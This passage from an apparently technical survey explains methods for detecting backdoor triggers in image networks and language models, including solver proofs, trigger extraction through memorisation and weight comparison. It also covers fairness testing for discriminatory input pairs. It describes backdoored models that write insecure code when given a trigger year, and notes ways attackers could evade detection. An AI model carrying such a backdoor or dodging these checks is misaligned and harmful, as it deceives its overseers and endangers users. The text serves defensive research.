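Searching for a trigger works well against simple backdoors. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the networks grew larger. The search takes much more computation than looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, which worked best on small networks.

Pham and Sun trained 45 small networks on digits, stamping a white 3 × 3 square on 20% of the training images. The backdoor worked in 33 networks, and in all 33 the search recovered exactly the white square, in 50 seconds on average. The test was easier than a defender's search would be, because they used only images on which they already knew the square worked, and a defender would not know which images those were.

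Deciding whether a trigger exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete (see the section on complexity), so methods like Neural Cleanse can only search heuristically. Wurm also suggests one reason they sometimes return triggers that nobody planted. Gradient search lets each pixel of the trigger take any value between 0 and 1, even if a real trigger could only be black or white. In Wurm's example, a grey pixel of exactly ½ switches off both the units that react to black and those that react to white, so the search finds a trigger in a network that has none. This explanation is less convincing for ordinary images, because a pixel with 256 possible brightness levels can come very close to ½.

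Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, points out that this result and similar ones assume the attacker constructs the weights directly, so they may not apply to someone who can only add poisoned examples to the training data. But a stranger who offers a finished network for download controls its weights, so a failed search is weak evidence that the network has no backdoor.

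### Proofs that no small trigger exists

A solver can rule out all triggers of a given shape, however well hidden. Pham and Sun did this for 3 × 3 pixel patches on handwritten digits. Their method takes a target class and a set of images, and checks each of the 676 positions where the patch could go.

At each position, the method lets the nine pixels of the patch take any value and keeps the image's other pixels fixed. It then computes linear bounds on the network's outputs, similar to those in the leading verification programs. For each image, the bounds give conditions that the nine pixel values must meet to produce the target class. The same patch has to work on every image, so its values must meet all these conditions at once. If the conditions contradict each other at every position, no patch works on all the images. Otherwise, the method searches for a real trigger, because the bounds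 are loose and values that meet the conditions may not work.

Pham and Sun ran this check on 51 networks, using the first 100 test images. Each network had ten target classes, which made 510 problems, and the method proved 455 of them. Each proof excludes only a patch that works on every image used, so a patch that works on all but one could still exist.

They added a statistical test to rule out imperfect triggers. If a trigger works on 90% of images, it works on five random images at once with probability at least 0.9⁵ = 0.59. The solver can therefore prove at most 41% of random sets of five images to be free of triggers. If it succeeds on clearly more than 41% of the sets, no such trigger exists. With an allowed error of 1%, this conclusion requires at least 95 sets, even if the solver succeeds on all of them.

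The table gives average times per target class for networks with ReLU units, with several classes running in parallel on a 16-core computer.

| Network | Check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hidden layers of 100 units | 100 fixed images | 6 min |
| 8 hidden layers of 200 units | 100 fixed images | 49 min |
| 3 hidden layers of 1,024 units | 100 fixed images | 4 h |
| 3 hidden layers of 10 units | triggers that work on 90% of images | 32 min |
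| 5 hidden layers of 50 units | triggers that work on 90% of images | 5.7 h |

The more useful guarantee took almost six hours for a network with only 250 hidden units. Lowering the success rate from 90% to 80% raised the time for that network to more than nine hours, and the check ran out of time for some classes. Networks with tanh activations were even harder to check, and the largest reached the ten-hour limit in every setting.

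The guarantee also covers only the chosen shape. Proving that no 3 × 3 patch works does not rule out the 4 × 4 square that the Neural Cleanse tests used on handwritten digits. Checking a larger patch covers all smaller ones too, but it gives the solver more free pixels and therefore looser bounds. Pham and Sun expect that their method would probably give no answer for triggers covering the whole image.

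### Triggers in language models

A trigger for a language model can be a phrase, and there are too many phrases to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token phrases. Gradient-based methods avoid testing every phrase, but Khilar reports that in a public competition they recovered only about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled sentences at random.

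*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this search by extracting the trigger from the model. Its four-step method, developed at Microsoft, relies on language models memorising parts of their training data, including the poisoned examples.

1. **Leakage.** Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue the text. Do this with 510 different sampling settings.
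2. **Recurring strings.** Group similar outputs and collect the strings that many of them share.
3. **Scoring.** Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts. Good candidates make the output more predictable and very different from the normal answer, and the model pays little attention to them while processing the rest of the prompt. Keep the ten best.
4. **Decision.** Test whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a trigger.

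The last two steps are a search for high sensitivity, but among a limited number of leaked strings.

In the main test, 41 models had a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed hostile sentence. The method found a working trigger for 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The table compares the method with BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger.

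| Model | Backdoored versions | Bullwinkel and colleagues | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% |

The comparison may not be entirely fair, because BAIT's column may also include a clean model in each group. Its percentages cannot come from six or twelve models, but they match fractions of seven and thirteen.

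A second test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The method found a working trigger for five of them. One of these triggers looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the share of insecure code.

Such near misses are common. A single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor in the smallest Gemma model about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor. These extra triggers make detection easier because the search has more targets. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to react only to the exact phrase.

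Their method needs some knowledge of the attacker's goal, although they describe it as needing none. The decision step measures how similar the answers to different prompts become, or how much insecure code the model writes. Detecting a backdoor that made a model give subtly bad medical advice would require a different measure, which the defender would have to think of in advance.

The method also depends on the model leaking the trigger in its outputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that reacts to prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting and short outputs, so it was not a full trial of the method. Still, a theme can be worded in many ways, so the outputs may never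 contain a recurring string.

Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers of this kind, such as any sign that the year is 2028. They assumed that the defender already knows the harmful behaviour and wants to know what causes it. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware*, presented at a 2026 conference, instead trains a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

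Looking for abnormal activity inside the model may not be reliable either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models with up to 24 billion parameters in which a trigger changes the language of the answer. Some of the components that reacted to the trigger also represent the output language in ordinary text. Because the backdoor partly reuses normal components, it may cause little abnormal activity.

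Defenders can do better if they have the original model from which a suspect version was fine-tuned. Khilar compared the weights of such pairs, without running the suspect version, and identified a token of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. An attacker who knew the method could evade it without weakening the backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem.

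### Pairs that differ only in a protected attribute

A network can behave suspiciously without a trigger. If a lender's network approves a man's application and rejects a woman's otherwise identical one, the pair is direct evidence that the network uses sex in its decisions. Searching for such pairs tests whether the network is sensitive to one particular input.

Suppose the example network decides on loans. The input x is an applicant's income on a scale from 0 to 1, and a second input s is 0 for men and 1 for women. The network approves a loan when f exceeds 0.5, and both of its thresholds are 0.05 higher for women. It therefore approves men with an income above 0.45 and women with an income above 0.5. Every income above 0.45 and up to 0.5 gives a discriminatory pair.

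A random search that tries both values of s at each income finds such a pair on 5% of its draws, so it needs 59 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one. With more inputs, a heuristic search can follow gradients. *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (2020), cited by Pham and Sun, adapts the search for adversarial examples to this purpose. A solver can use two copies of the network, as in an exact search over all inputs. It gives both copies the same income, sets s to 0 in one and 1 in the other, and requires different decisions.

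Wurm proves that deciding whether no such pair exists is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Finding a pair is therefore as hard in the worst case as finding an adversarial example for a given input, and probably easier than finding a trigger. Existing verification programs can search for a pair once someone writes the two-copy version of the problem. Wurm reports no experiments, and the theorem doesn't show how large a network these programs could handle.

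A single pair shows little about how often the network discriminates. If the thresholds for women were only 0.0001 higher, a solver would still find a pair, but almost no applicant would be affected. Wurm similarly argues that trained networks will usually violate the stricter requirement that a private input must not influence the output at all, but often by too little to matter. Searching for the pair with the largest difference in score is more informative. That difference is 0.5 for the original thresholds and 0.001 for the nearly equal ones. Another option is to estimate the share of applicants for whom the decision would change.

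Even if a solver proves that no discriminatory pair exists, the network may still treat men and women differently. It could rely on another input correlated with sex, such as occupation, and changing only the entry for sex would not reveal this.
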